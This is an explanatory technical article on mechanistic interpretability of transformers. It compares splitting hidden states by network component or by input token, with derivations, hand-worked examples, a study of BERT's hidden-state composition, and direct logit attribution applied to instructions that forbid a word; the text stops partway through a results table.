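# Splitting a transformer's hidden states by input token or by network component

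## Hidden states and the two ways to split them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. A stack of layers updates these vectors, one layer after another, and the model uses the final vector at the last position to score every candidate for the next token. A hidden state is the vector for one position after a given layer.

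A hidden state has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Single entries have no fixed meaning. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that one could rotate the whole vector space, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. To learn what a hidden state contains, researchers therefore often write it as a sum of vectors whose origins they know, and study those vectors instead.

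Researchers can split a hidden state vector into a sum of parts in two ways. A component-wise split has one part for each piece of the network that added something to the vector, so it shows what each piece contributed. A token-wise split has one part for each input token, usually with a remainder that belongs to no token, and shows which inputs the vector came from. Both sums equal the original vector. The component-wise sum follows directly from how a transformer is built, while the token-wise sum requires some extra decisions, as the network's equations show.

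### From tokens to logits

The equations below describe a decoder, a transformer that predicts text from left to right, so each position can use only itself and earlier positions. They follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), with the constant vectors added back where they matter. The text has tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and every hidden state has $d$ entries.

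The embedding turns each token into a starting vector:

$$x_i^0 = e(t_i) + p_i$$

Here $e(t_i)$ is a learned vector for the token and $p_i$ encodes its position. (Some models drop $p_i$ and bring in position inside the attention step.)

Before a block of the network reads a vector, the model normalises it:

$$N(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The numbers $m(y)$ and $s(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $y$, the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each normalisation step has its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Models such as Llama 2 use a simpler variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

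Attention heads move information between positions. A head $h$ in layer $l$ multiplies the normalised vectors $\hat{x}_i = N(x_i^{l-1})$ by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q \hat{x}_i, \qquad k_j = W_K \hat{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V \hat{x}_j$$

The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets an attention weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

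where $d_h$ is the length of a query. The weights at position $i$ are positive and add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix brings the result back to $d$ entries:

$$A_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

The positions $j$ in this sum are the head's source positions. The queries and keys determine the weight on each source position, and the values and output matrix determine the vector that gets weighted. Textbooks usually describe concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding up the outputs, so a single head can count as a component.

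The model adds the heads' outputs to the vector that was already there:

$$u_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h A_i^{l,h}$$

Then a feed-forward block works on each position separately:

$$F_i^l = W_{\text{out}}\; g\big(W_{\text{in}} N(u_i^l) + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The activation function $g$ bends each entry; one common choice, ReLU, sets negative entries to zero. The entries of $g(\cdot)$ are the block's neurons. Their result joins the sum as well:

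$$x_i^l = u_i^l + F_i^l$$

This running sum at each position, to which every component adds its output, is the residual stream. After the last layer $L$ the model normalises once more and multiplies by a matrix with one row per word in its vocabulary:

$$z_i = W_U\, N(x_i^L)$$

The entries of $z_i$ are the logits, the scores of the candidate next tokens, and a final exponential step turns them into probabilities.

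### The sum over components

Each layer only ever adds to the stream, so one can substitute each update into the next and arrive at

$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h} A_i^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} F_i^l$$

This is the component-wise split, and it is exact. To get the parts, one runs the model once and records the output of each head and each feed-forward block. If the attention blocks have constant vectors, these form one more term. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) groups the parts more coarsely into four terms, one each for the input, the feed-forward blocks, the attention blocks and the constants. It applies this split to BERT, which normalises after each addition rather than before each block, so every later normalisation rescales everything already in the stream, including the input term.

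Here, "wrote" means only that a component was the last to put a vector into the stream, even if it just reworked something an earlier head had fetched. Large parts can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove earlier content by writing its negative, in which case the split shows two large contributions that leave almost nothing in the finished hidden state. Making the parts add up in the logits as well as in the hidden state also requires accounting for the last normalisation, whose scale depends on all the parts together.

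Some recent models no longer have a plain residual stream. The DeepSeek-V4 series, according to its developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), widens the stream into several parallel ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, give the update for the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters:

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^\top \mathcal{F}_l\big(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

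$X_l$ holds the four streams as rows, $\mathcal{F}_l$ is an attention or feed-forward block, and the three matrices $H$ control how the block reads from the streams, how it writes to them and how the streams mix. All three depend partly on the current token. The hidden state can still be unrolled into a sum, but each component's output is multiplied by its write weights and by every later mixing matrix, and the sum is linear only if those weights are fixed at their values for this input. In practice, the mixing varies little. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each mixing matrix in the first 22 of 43 layers with its average over a sample of web text, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 0.2%. Removing the mixing in those layers raised it by 41%, so an analyst can treat the mixing matrices as nearly constant but cannot leave them out.

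*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another departure, in which the model replaces the plain running sum with a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs and computes new weights for each token. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques tacitly assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The claim that the component-wise split requires no extra work is therefore limited to the standard design.

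### The sum over input tokens

The token-wise split has the form

$$x_i^L = \sum_{k \le i} x_{i,k}^L + b_i^L$$

where $x_{i,k}^L$ is the share of the hidden state at position $i$ that came from input token $k$, and $b_i^L$ is the bias part, the share that comes from the network's constant vectors. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, build it up layer by layer. At the embedding each position consists wholly of its own token, so $x_{i,i}^0 = x_i^0$ and every other part is zero. The task is then to push each part through the layers separately and still have the total come out right.

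Splitting hidden states into a sum of parts would be trivial in a purely linear network, because a matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of the results. A transformer has three nonlinear operations. Normalisation divides by $s(y)$, which depends on the whole vector. Attention weights come from products of queries and keys followed by an exponential. For the activation function $g$, $g(a+b)$ generally does not equal $g(a)+g(b)$.

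The remedy is freezing. One runs the model normally, stores the attention weights and the normalisation scales, and then treats them as constants while the parts pass through. A token's share of a normalised vector becomes

$$\hat{x}_{i,k} = \frac{x_{i,k}^{l-1} - m(x_{i,k}^{l-1})}{s(x_i^{l-1})} \odot \gamma$$

with the standard deviation of the undivided vector in the denominator; the learned shift $\beta$ goes to the bias part. A head's output splits in the same manner:

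$$A_{i,k}^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \hat{x}_{j,k}$$

The split uses the stored weights $a_{ij}$, but the activation function needs a rule for dividing its output among tokens. Oh and Schuler replace the curve with its tangent line at the point each neuron reached, and the resulting terms add up exactly on the given input. Other rules can also give the right total while assigning a token a different share of it, so exactness does not determine which rule to use.

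Once the parts exist, the two splits fit together. Every component's output has a share for each token, and therefore

$$x_{i,k}^L = x_{i,k}^0 + \sum_{l,h} A_{i,k}^{l,h} + \sum_l F_{i,k}^l$$

Both splits can be shown in a table with a row for each component, a column for each input token, and an extra column for the bias part. Summing a row gives that component's output, and summing a column gives that token's share. *DePass* (2025) writes any such split as a sum of $M$ parts, and gets the token-wise case by assigning one part to each token at the embedding. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also gets scores for both components and tokens from a single linear graph, which it builds by freezing.

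Freezing the attention weights hides what determined them. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which a model with attention but no feed-forward blocks is run twice, and the second run reuses the attention weights recorded on the first. The logits of the second run are then a linear function of the tokens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls freezing standard practice and notes that its graphs show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it.

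Ameisen and colleagues also describe a language model that completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the frozen analysis, the word "National" has almost no influence on that answer. They suspect that the word acts mainly on the attention weights, which the method holds fixed. If they are right, a small share in a token-wise split is weak evidence that a token was unimportant. Deleting the word and running the model again would let the attention weights change, and could give a quite different answer.

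### Input tokens and source positions

The equation for a head's token shares has two indices that are easy to confuse. The index $j$ is the source position the head reads from in layer $l$, and $k$ is an original input token. In the first layer the two coincide, because the vector at position $j$ still contains only token $j$. From the second layer on, that vector may also contain contributions from every earlier token, so a large attention weight on $j$ no longer means a large contribution from token $j$.

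Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this mixing goes. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, takes the gradient of a hidden state with respect to each input embedding, that is, how strongly the hidden state reacts to a tiny change in that embedding, and turns the sizes of these gradients into shares:

$$c_{k,i}^{\,l} = \frac{\lVert \partial x_i^l / \partial x_k^0 \rVert}{\sum_m \lVert \partial x_i^l / \partial x_m^0 \rVert}$$

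One study split the hidden states of the 12-layer base version of BERT by input token, using 21,723 tokens from a collection of paraphrases. A token's median share of the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the first three layers, the token at a position was always the largest contributor to the hidden state there, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions. Most of the contribution from other tokens came from close neighbours, though distant tokens contributed more in the deeper layers than in the earlier ones.

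However, a hidden state can evidently be mostly context by this measure and still identify its own token. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer hidden states back to input embeddings, then searched for the nearest embedding in the same sentence. This found the right token 93% of the time.

These percentages are gradient-based measures of sensitivity, not the sizes of the parts $x_{i,k}$. The gradient lets attention weights and scales vary, while a token-wise split holds them fixed. BERT also reads in both directions, whereas in a decoder the first position receives only its own token and later positions have progressively more to mix. The warning about attention still applies to decoders. Brunner and colleagues direct it at studies that draw attention weights as links between words, and at methods that add up the attention a position receives across layers as though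 the position held the same content in each.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The component-wise split is also called "layer-wise", which invites confusion with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method usually used to attribute a model's output to its inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to find which pixels of an image led a classifier to its decision. It is called "layer-wise" because it starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, in proportion to what each unit contributed in the forward pass. In a language model, it normally ends at the embeddings, with one score per input token.

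Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, state the rule that the total stays the same at every layer. With $R_t^l$ for the relevance of position $t$ after layer $l$ and $z$ for the single logit that the method explains, and leaving aside what the constants absorb,

$$z = \sum_{t} R_t^{\,l} \qquad \text{for every layer } l \text{ from } L \text{ down to } 0$$

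Only the scores $R_t^0$ belong to input tokens. Stopping the backward pass at a middle layer gives scores for source positions, whose vectors already mix information from several input tokens. The pass can also stop at components. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped it at the attention heads of a chosen layer because it studied the relevance of heads.

The usual version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers freezes the attention weights and the standard deviation in each normalisation, as the token-wise split does. A variant called AttnLRP leaves the attention weights unfrozen and sends part of the relevance back through the queries and keys, so its scores can include a token's influence on where the model attends. Confusingly, Arras and colleagues also use "layer-wise contributions" for the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, the component-wise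 sense.

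## A two-token network worked out by hand

The network in this example has two tokens, one attention head, one neuron and hidden states with two entries. It has no normalisation and no constant vectors, so only the attention weights and the activation function need freezing. The embeddings are

$$x_1^0 = (2, 0), \qquad x_2^0 = (0, 1)$$

and the model predicts from position 2. There the head puts a weight of 0.5 on each position and copies what it reads, and the result joins the residual stream:

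$$A_2 = 0.5\,(2,0) + 0.5\,(0,1) = (1,\ 0.5), \qquad u_2 = (0,1) + (1,\ 0.5) = (1,\ 1.5)$$

The neuron has input weights $(2,-1)$, so its input is $a = 2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1.5 = 0.5$. ReLU leaves this unchanged because it is positive. The neuron multiplies its output vector $(6,0)$ by 0.5 and adds the result, $(3,0)$, to the hidden state, giving a final hidden state of $(4,\ 1.5)$. The logit is the first entry, 4.

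### The table of components and tokens

The component-wise split takes the first entry of each component's output, which is 0 for the embedding, 1 for the head and 3 for the neuron.

The token-wise split groups the contributions at position 2 by the input token they came from. Token 1 reaches position 2 only through the head, as $(1,0)$. Token 2 arrives both as the position's own embedding, $(0,1)$, and as the head's copy, $(0,\ 0.5)$, for a total of $(0,\ 1.5)$. Applying the neuron's input weights to each token's share gives $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = -1.5$, which sum to the neuron's input of 0.5. If the neuron passes each part on unchanged, as it did with their sum, token 1's share becomes $2 \cdot 6 = 12$ and token 2's becomes $-1.5 \cdot 6 = -9$.

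| Contribution to the logit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feed-forward neuron | 12 | −9 | 3 |
| Column sum | 13 | −9 | 4 |

In the component-wise split (the row sums), the neuron supplies three quarters of the logit and no component contributes negatively. The token-wise split (the column sums) shows two large contributions of opposite sign. Token 2's own first entry is zero, so its −9 comes entirely from lowering the neuron's activation.

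### Three rules for dividing a neuron's output

Passing each part on unchanged is only one option, and published methods handle this step differently. Let $a = \sum_k a_k$ be a neuron's input, $g(a)$ its output and $c_k$ the share of that output assigned to token $k$.

With the tangent line of Oh and Schuler, the slope multiplies each token's part and the intercept goes to the bias part:

$$c_k = g'(a)\, a_k, \qquad c_{\text{bias}} = g(a) - g'(a)\, a$$

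Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, instead draw a line from the origin to the point the neuron reached. The slope is then output divided by input, and no intercept is left over:

$$c_k = \frac{g(a)}{a}\, a_k$$

This rule assumes that $g(0) = 0$ and that $g$ never decreases. Modarressi and colleagues also divide the network's constant vectors among the tokens, so their split has no bias part. The example has no constant vectors to divide.

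*DePass* sets the shares with a softmax, the same exponential formula that produces attention weights:

$$c_k = g(a)\, \frac{\exp(a_k)}{\sum_m \exp(a_m)}$$

In the example, the tangent has slope 1 and intercept 0, and output divided by input is $0.5/0.5 = 1$, so the tangent rule and the ratio rule both give 13 and −9. The two rules agree for ReLU in general. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved this for whole networks. They showed that when every activation function is ReLU, a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which amounts to using the ratio at every neuron, gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient.

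The softmax rule gives a very different split. Since $\exp(2) \approx 7.39$ and $\exp(-1.5) \approx 0.22$, token 1 gets about 97% of the neuron's contribution of 3. Adding the 1 it had from the head brings its total to about 3.91, and token 2 gets the remaining 0.09. Softmax shares are always positive, so token 2 gets a little credit for a neuron it was suppressing. A token with no effect on the neuron also gets some, because $\exp(0) = 1$. For example, a third token placed before these two and receiving practically no attention would get about 0.35 of the logit, more than token 2, whereas the other two rules would give it nothing. *DePass* concedes that the softmax began as a heuristic and defends it by its results in token-removal tests.

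Under all three rules, the parts add up to exactly 4, the logit. The row sums (0, 1 and 3) are also the same under every rule, because the rules only split a component's output after the component has produced it.

### The same network with GELU

Many transformers use a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines one common choice as

$$\text{GELU}(a) = a\,\Phi(a)$$

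where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $a$. Output divided by input is therefore just $\Phi(a)$. The slope of the tangent has an extra term, as the derivation in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) shows:

$$\text{GELU}'(a) = \Phi(a) + a\,\varphi(a)$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. At $a = 0.5$ the ratio is about 0.69 and the slope about 0.87. The neuron now outputs 0.35 instead of 0.5, it contributes 2.07 to the logit, and the logit falls to 3.07.

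| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Bias part | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent slope plus intercept | 11.41 | −7.81 | −0.53 | 3.07 |
| Output divided by input | 9.30 | −6.22 | 0 | 3.07 |
| Softmax shares | 3.01 | 0.06 | 0 | 3.07 |

Any discrepancy of 0.01 is due to rounding. The tangent rule now produces a bias part even though the network has no constant vectors. This part is the intercept of the tangent line, and it would change with a different input. The component totals are again 0, 1 and 2.07 under every rule.

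The tangent and ratio rules can disagree about sign. GELU is slightly negative for negative inputs, and at $a = -1$ its slope is about −0.08 while the ratio is 0.16, so each token's share of that neuron's output has opposite signs under the two rules. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that GELU breaks their assumption in this region but ignore it because the values there are small. That seems reasonable for a single neuron, but a feed-forward block has thousands, and the small values could add up.

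Some evidence from real models suggests that rules of this kind matter. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) estimated how a model's output would change if a component's activations were replaced with those from a slightly different prompt, and compared the estimates with actual replacements on 100 pairs of prompts. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, estimates from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, while estimates that used the ratio for activation functions reached 0.956. The second method also froze the attention weights and normalisation scales, so the activation rule can't account for all of the improvement.

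Newer models often have gated neurons, which multiply two numbers computed from the same hidden state, a gate and a value. Splitting the hidden states of these models also requires a rule for dividing credit for the product. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes the gate and traces only the value. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give half the credit to the gate and half to the value, and Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, make the proportion adjustable. Suppose one token alone sets the gate to 2 and another alone sets the value to 3, so the neuron outputs 6. The token that sets the gate gets none of that 6 under Golden's rule and 3 under the equal split.

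### Removing a token or a component

If a part measures what a token or component contributed to the logit, subtracting it should predict the logit without that token or component. Oh and Schuler define ablating a token as subtracting its part from the logits, without running the model again. In the ReLU network, we can check the prediction by setting a vector to zero and recomputing the logit. The attention weights stay at 0.5 throughout, which favours the split because changes in attention cannot make its predictions wrong.

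| Removed | Logit predicted by subtraction | Logit after recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | 4 − (−9) = 13 | 13 |
| Token 1 | 4 − 13 = −9 | 0 |
| Attention output | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 |

Both splits rebuild the hidden state exactly, and each of them gets an ablation wrong.

Removing token 2 raises the neuron's input from 0.5 to 2. The input is still positive, so the frozen ReLU slope of 1 remains correct. Removing token 1 lowers the input to −1.5 and switches the neuron off, but the subtraction still uses a slope of 1 and wrongly gives −9. If one shrinks token 1 gradually instead of deleting it, the table predicts the logit correctly until the token has lost a quarter of its size, at which point the neuron's input reaches zero.

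Large models have no such margin. Golden used freezing to rebuild the output vectors of models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families as sums over input tokens, with a relative error of about one in a million. He reports that the reconstruction holds only at the exact input he computed it for, not at nearby inputs.

The softmax rule moves the error to the removal of token 2. It predicts a logit of 0.09 after removing token 1, close to the true 0, but 3.91 after removing token 2, where the true logit is 13. No rule could predict every removal correctly here. Removing token 1 lowers the logit by 4, removing token 2 raises it by 9, and removing both lowers it by 4, so the two parts would have to be 4 and −9 and yet add up to 4. Shapley values, which average a token's effect over every order in which one could add the tokens, are 8.5 and −4.5, and miss both single removals by 4.5.

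Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for five attribution methods, including the relevance-propagation form of the ratio rule. These methods predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. The paper's explanation is that one number per input cannot represent interactions between inputs.

Two networks that behave differently can also have the same split. If the ReLU is removed so that the neuron passes its input straight through, the logit on this input is still 4 and every cell of the table under the tangent or ratio rule is the same. But removing token 1 now gives −9, as the table implies, instead of 0. An analyst therefore cannot determine from the table alone which of the two results deleting token 1 would produce. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem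 about this kind of ambiguity. The theorem covers methods, such as Shapley-based ones, whose scores add up to the change in output from a baseline and which treat non-interacting inputs separately. For reasonably flexible classes of model, using such scores to infer how a model would respond to a changed input may be no better than random guessing. The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs.

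The prediction for the attention output fails for a different reason, and would fail even without the ReLU. The head's direct contribution is 1, but its output also feeds into the neuron, and the component-wise split counts the result as the neuron's contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes the direct effect of changing a component, which is the effect on the output while all other components keep their values, from the total effect, which also includes the resulting changes downstream. In the example, removing the head's output has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of −4.

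We can try to correct the prediction by including the head's indirect effect through the neuron. The head's output $(1,\ 0.5)$ supplied $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ of the neuron's input, which adds $1.5 \cdot 6 = 9$ to the logit at the frozen slope. With its direct contribution of 1, the head's full score is 10, and the embedding at position 2 scores −6. These scores also add up to 4. Jantsch and colleagues compute such scores for all components at once by sending the direction that the logit reads backwards through the frozen network. Subtracting the head's full score predicts a logit of −6 when its output is removed, which is 6 too low, whereas the prediction from the direct contribution alone was 3 too high. The new prediction is still wrong because removing the head's output again switches the neuron off, which no frozen slope accounts for.

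In large models, direct and total effects can differ widely. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how DeepMind's language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions and measured both effects for the 45 components with the highest direct effects. Total effects correlated "only somewhat" with direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one attention head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came mostly through other heads.

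## Splitting by component: BERT embeddings and forbidden words

Researchers have used the component-wise split to study what BERT's hidden states consist of and which parts of a chat model make it more likely to output a word the user has forbidden.

*How to Dissect a Muppet*, by Timothee Mickus, Denis Paperno and Mathieu Constant, introduced the four-term split of BERT's hidden states, which the paper calls embeddings. BERT learned its task by filling in masked words. For one position, the split is

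$$x^L = x_{\text{in}} + x_{\text{att}} + x_{\text{ff}} + x_{\text{bias}}$$

with one part each for the input, the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks and the constant vectors (the bias part).

### Rescaling by later normalisations

Since BERT normalises after every addition, the size of a block's part depends partly on how many normalisations come after it. Number the blocks of the 12-layer base version from 1 to 24, with attention odd and feed-forward even. If block $\lambda$ adds the vector $o_\lambda$, the share of it that reaches the final hidden state is

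$$\left(\prod_{\lambda'=\lambda}^{24} \frac{\gamma_{\lambda'}}{s_{\lambda'}}\right) \odot o_\lambda$$

where $\gamma_{\lambda'}$ and $s_{\lambda'}$ are the learned gain and the standard deviation at each normalisation. The first layer's attention output passes through 24 normalisations and the last layer's feed-forward output through only one. If every normalisation shrank its contents by a tenth, the early output would keep about 8% of its size and the late one 90%. The input passes through 25, because BERT also normalises once before the first layer.

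The bias part holds the learned shifts $\beta$ and the constant vectors that the attention and feed-forward blocks add at their outputs. It also holds the constants in the attention values, which pass through a head unchanged because its attention weights add up to one. Mickus and colleagues also put the means that the normalisations subtract into the bias part, although these depend on the input. One could instead subtract each part's own mean from that part, and the four parts would still add up to the hidden state, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. What counts as bias is therefore partly a matter of convention.

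### How much each part makes up

To compare a part $p$ with the whole hidden state, Mickus and colleagues use a normalised dot product:

$$\mu(x^L, p) = \frac{x^L \cdot p}{\lVert x^L \rVert^2}$$

A part scores high if it is long and points the same way as the total. The four scores add up to 1, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. A part that points against the total scores below zero, and the other three scores then add up to more than 1, so the scores are not quite percentages.

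In the two-token network worked out earlier, the hidden state $(4,\ 1.5)$ is the sum of $(0,1)$ from the embedding, $(1,\ 0.5)$ from the head and $(3,0)$ from the neuron. Their scores are 0.08, 0.26 and 0.66, while their shares of the logit are 0%, 25% and 75%. The embedding affects the hidden state's direction but adds nothing to this logit.

Mickus and colleagues computed the measure on 10,000 English sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, which contain almost 900,000 word pieces. The input part dominates at first and falls to 0.045 by the last layer. The attention part does not average above 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward part scores 0.4 or more in most layers. The bias part is the largest of the four at layer 11 and makes up as much as 23% of the final hidden state. It always lies within the same 50 of the model's 768 dimensions, so it pushes every hidden state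 toward one region of the space. Mickus and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why BERT's vectors point in such similar directions.

The paper also questions whether studies of attention alone can explain transformers if attention accounts for only 30% of the hidden state. This is a fair challenge, but the 30% includes only attention's direct output, not what feed-forward blocks computed from information that attention heads had moved between tokens. The paper does warn that its four terms are not independent.

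If the feed-forward blocks behaved almost linearly, one could trace their outputs further back with ordinary matrix multiplication. To test this, Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map from each block's inputs to its outputs. Depending on the layer, 30 to 60% of the variance remained unexplained. They mention a simple workaround for ReLU, which satisfies

$$g(a) = a + g(-a)$$

One can then pass every part of a neuron's input through unchanged and add the correction $g(-a)$ to the bias part. The parts sum to the correct output, but when a neuron is switched off and outputs zero, the token parts still pass through and the bias part cancels them.

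### Reading words, senses and names from single parts

Because a part's size does not show what information it carries, Mickus and colleagues gave classifiers single parts, and sums of parts, in place of the full hidden state. The classifiers had to recover masked words, choose the right sense of an ambiguous word, or find names of people, places and other entities. For masked words, the researchers tried both BERT's own output matrix and a newly trained one. The table gives accuracy in percent for every task except finding entities, which is scored by F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections.

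| Part used | Masked words, BERT's matrix | Masked words, new matrix | Word senses | Entities | Entities, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.1 | 15.1 | 58.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Attention | 39.6 | 49.3 | 66.7 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Feed-forward | 1.4 | 53.8 | 64.6 | 30.8 | 38.7 |
| Bias | 4.4 | 9.7 | 57.3 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| All four | 57.3 | 55.7 | 66.0 | 32.3 | 38.5 |

With BERT's own matrix, the feed-forward part is right only 1.4% of the time, which is worse than the 6% from always guessing "the". Adding the bias part raises accuracy to 48.8%. The feed-forward part does contain useful information, since it is the best single part when used with a new matrix, but BERT's matrix can't extract that information without the bias part. An analyst who scored each part only with BERT's own matrix would badly underrate the feed-forward part.

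For word senses, the attention part scores highest of the parts. Leaving the feed-forward part out of the full sum improves accuracy slightly, from 66.0% to 66.7%, and the gain appeared in all five training runs. Always choosing a word's most common sense gives 57%. The entity scores vary much more between runs, by several points in some setups, so they support little more than the conclusion that the attention part alone does about as well as the full sum.

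Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) changes the composition of the hidden state. Two versions of BERT, one fine-tuned to recognize entities and the other to answer questions, had much smaller input and bias parts than the original. The attention part's scores changed most. In the entity model, the changes were mainly in layer 8 and above, while in the question-answering model, the attention part had already changed considerably in the first layer. Mickus and Raúl Vázquez later applied the same split to translation models.

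### Direct logit attribution

For a model that predicts the next token, one can ask which components raised the score of a particular word. Direct logit attribution, for which researchers commonly cite Elhage and colleagues, measures how much each component's output adds to that word's logit. In a model that normalises by the root mean square, the attribution of word $w$ to a component with output $c$ is

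$$D_w(c) = W_U[w] \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{c}{\text{rms}(x^L)}\right)$$

where $W_U[w]$ is the row of the output matrix for that word. The denominator is the root mean square of the complete hidden state, frozen at its value for this input, so the attributions of all components add up to the logit. *Logit prisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how to split the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers further by treating more activations as constants.

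Freezing the denominator can make an attribution differ from the effect of removing the component, even when no later component uses its output. Suppose we add a final normalisation with a gain of 1 to the two-token network. The root mean square of $(4,\ 1.5)$ is 3.02, so the logit becomes $4/3.02 = 1.32$. The last column below shows how far the logit falls if we subtract one output from the final hidden state and normalise again.

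| Component | Attribution | Fall in logit when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | −0.08 |
| Attention head | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Neuron | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Sum | 1.32 | 0.44 |

Removing the neuron's output also shortens the hidden state, so the normalisation scales up what is left and makes up for nearly half the loss. The head has a positive attribution, yet removing it makes the logit rise slightly. For a component that is small compared with the whole stream, the fall is approximately

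$$D_w(c) - z_w\, \mu(x^L, c)$$

where $z_w$ is the logit and $\mu$ is the importance measure from the BERT study. In other words, a component that lengthens the stream lowers the logit indirectly, and a frozen denominator hides this.

The discrepancy is large in practice. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two quantities for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 stretches of text. On average, the quantities differed by 49% of the size of the true direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30 to 66%). The discrepancy disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the model to work without the nonlinear part of normalisation.

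Attributions can also mislead because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A component that raises every candidate's logit by 5 has an attribution of 5 for the word of interest but no effect on its probability. Chen and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the average of all rows of the output matrix, so their scores compare the word with an average word.

### Instructions not to say a word

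Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used direct logit attribution to study why a model often outputs a word right after an instruction not to use it. The figures here come from the revised version, for which Rana corrected several code errors and reran all the experiments.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word, such as "The capital of France is". They included idioms, facts, everyday knowledge and some deliberately surreal sentences. A separate language model answered each prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where it gave that word. Each prompt had a plain version and one that forbade the expected word by name.

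Rana calls the probability of the forbidden word in the plain version the semantic pressure, $P_0$. With the instruction, the model still produced the word in 5% of samples when the pressure was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. A logistic curve fitted to 40,000 samples gives the probability of a violation as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(2.95 - 2.76\, P_0)}$$

The curve describes averages well, but single prompts vary widely around it.

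For the internal analysis, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word and as a success otherwise. The high-pressure prompts, those with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, included 465 successes and 438 failures. Without the instruction, the word's first token had similar average probabilities in the two groups, 0.93 and 0.94. The instruction lowered the average to 0.22 in successes but only to 0.86 in failures. When Rana applied the output step to the hidden state after each layer, the groups separated only in layers 22 to 27.

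The feed-forward blocks in those layers pushed toward the forbidden word in both groups, and most strongly in the last layer. Attention pushed against it in the last few layers. For the high-pressure prompts with the instruction, layer 27 alone contributed the following amounts to the word's logit:

| Component in layer 27 | Successes | Failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | +9.66 | +12.43 | 2.77 |
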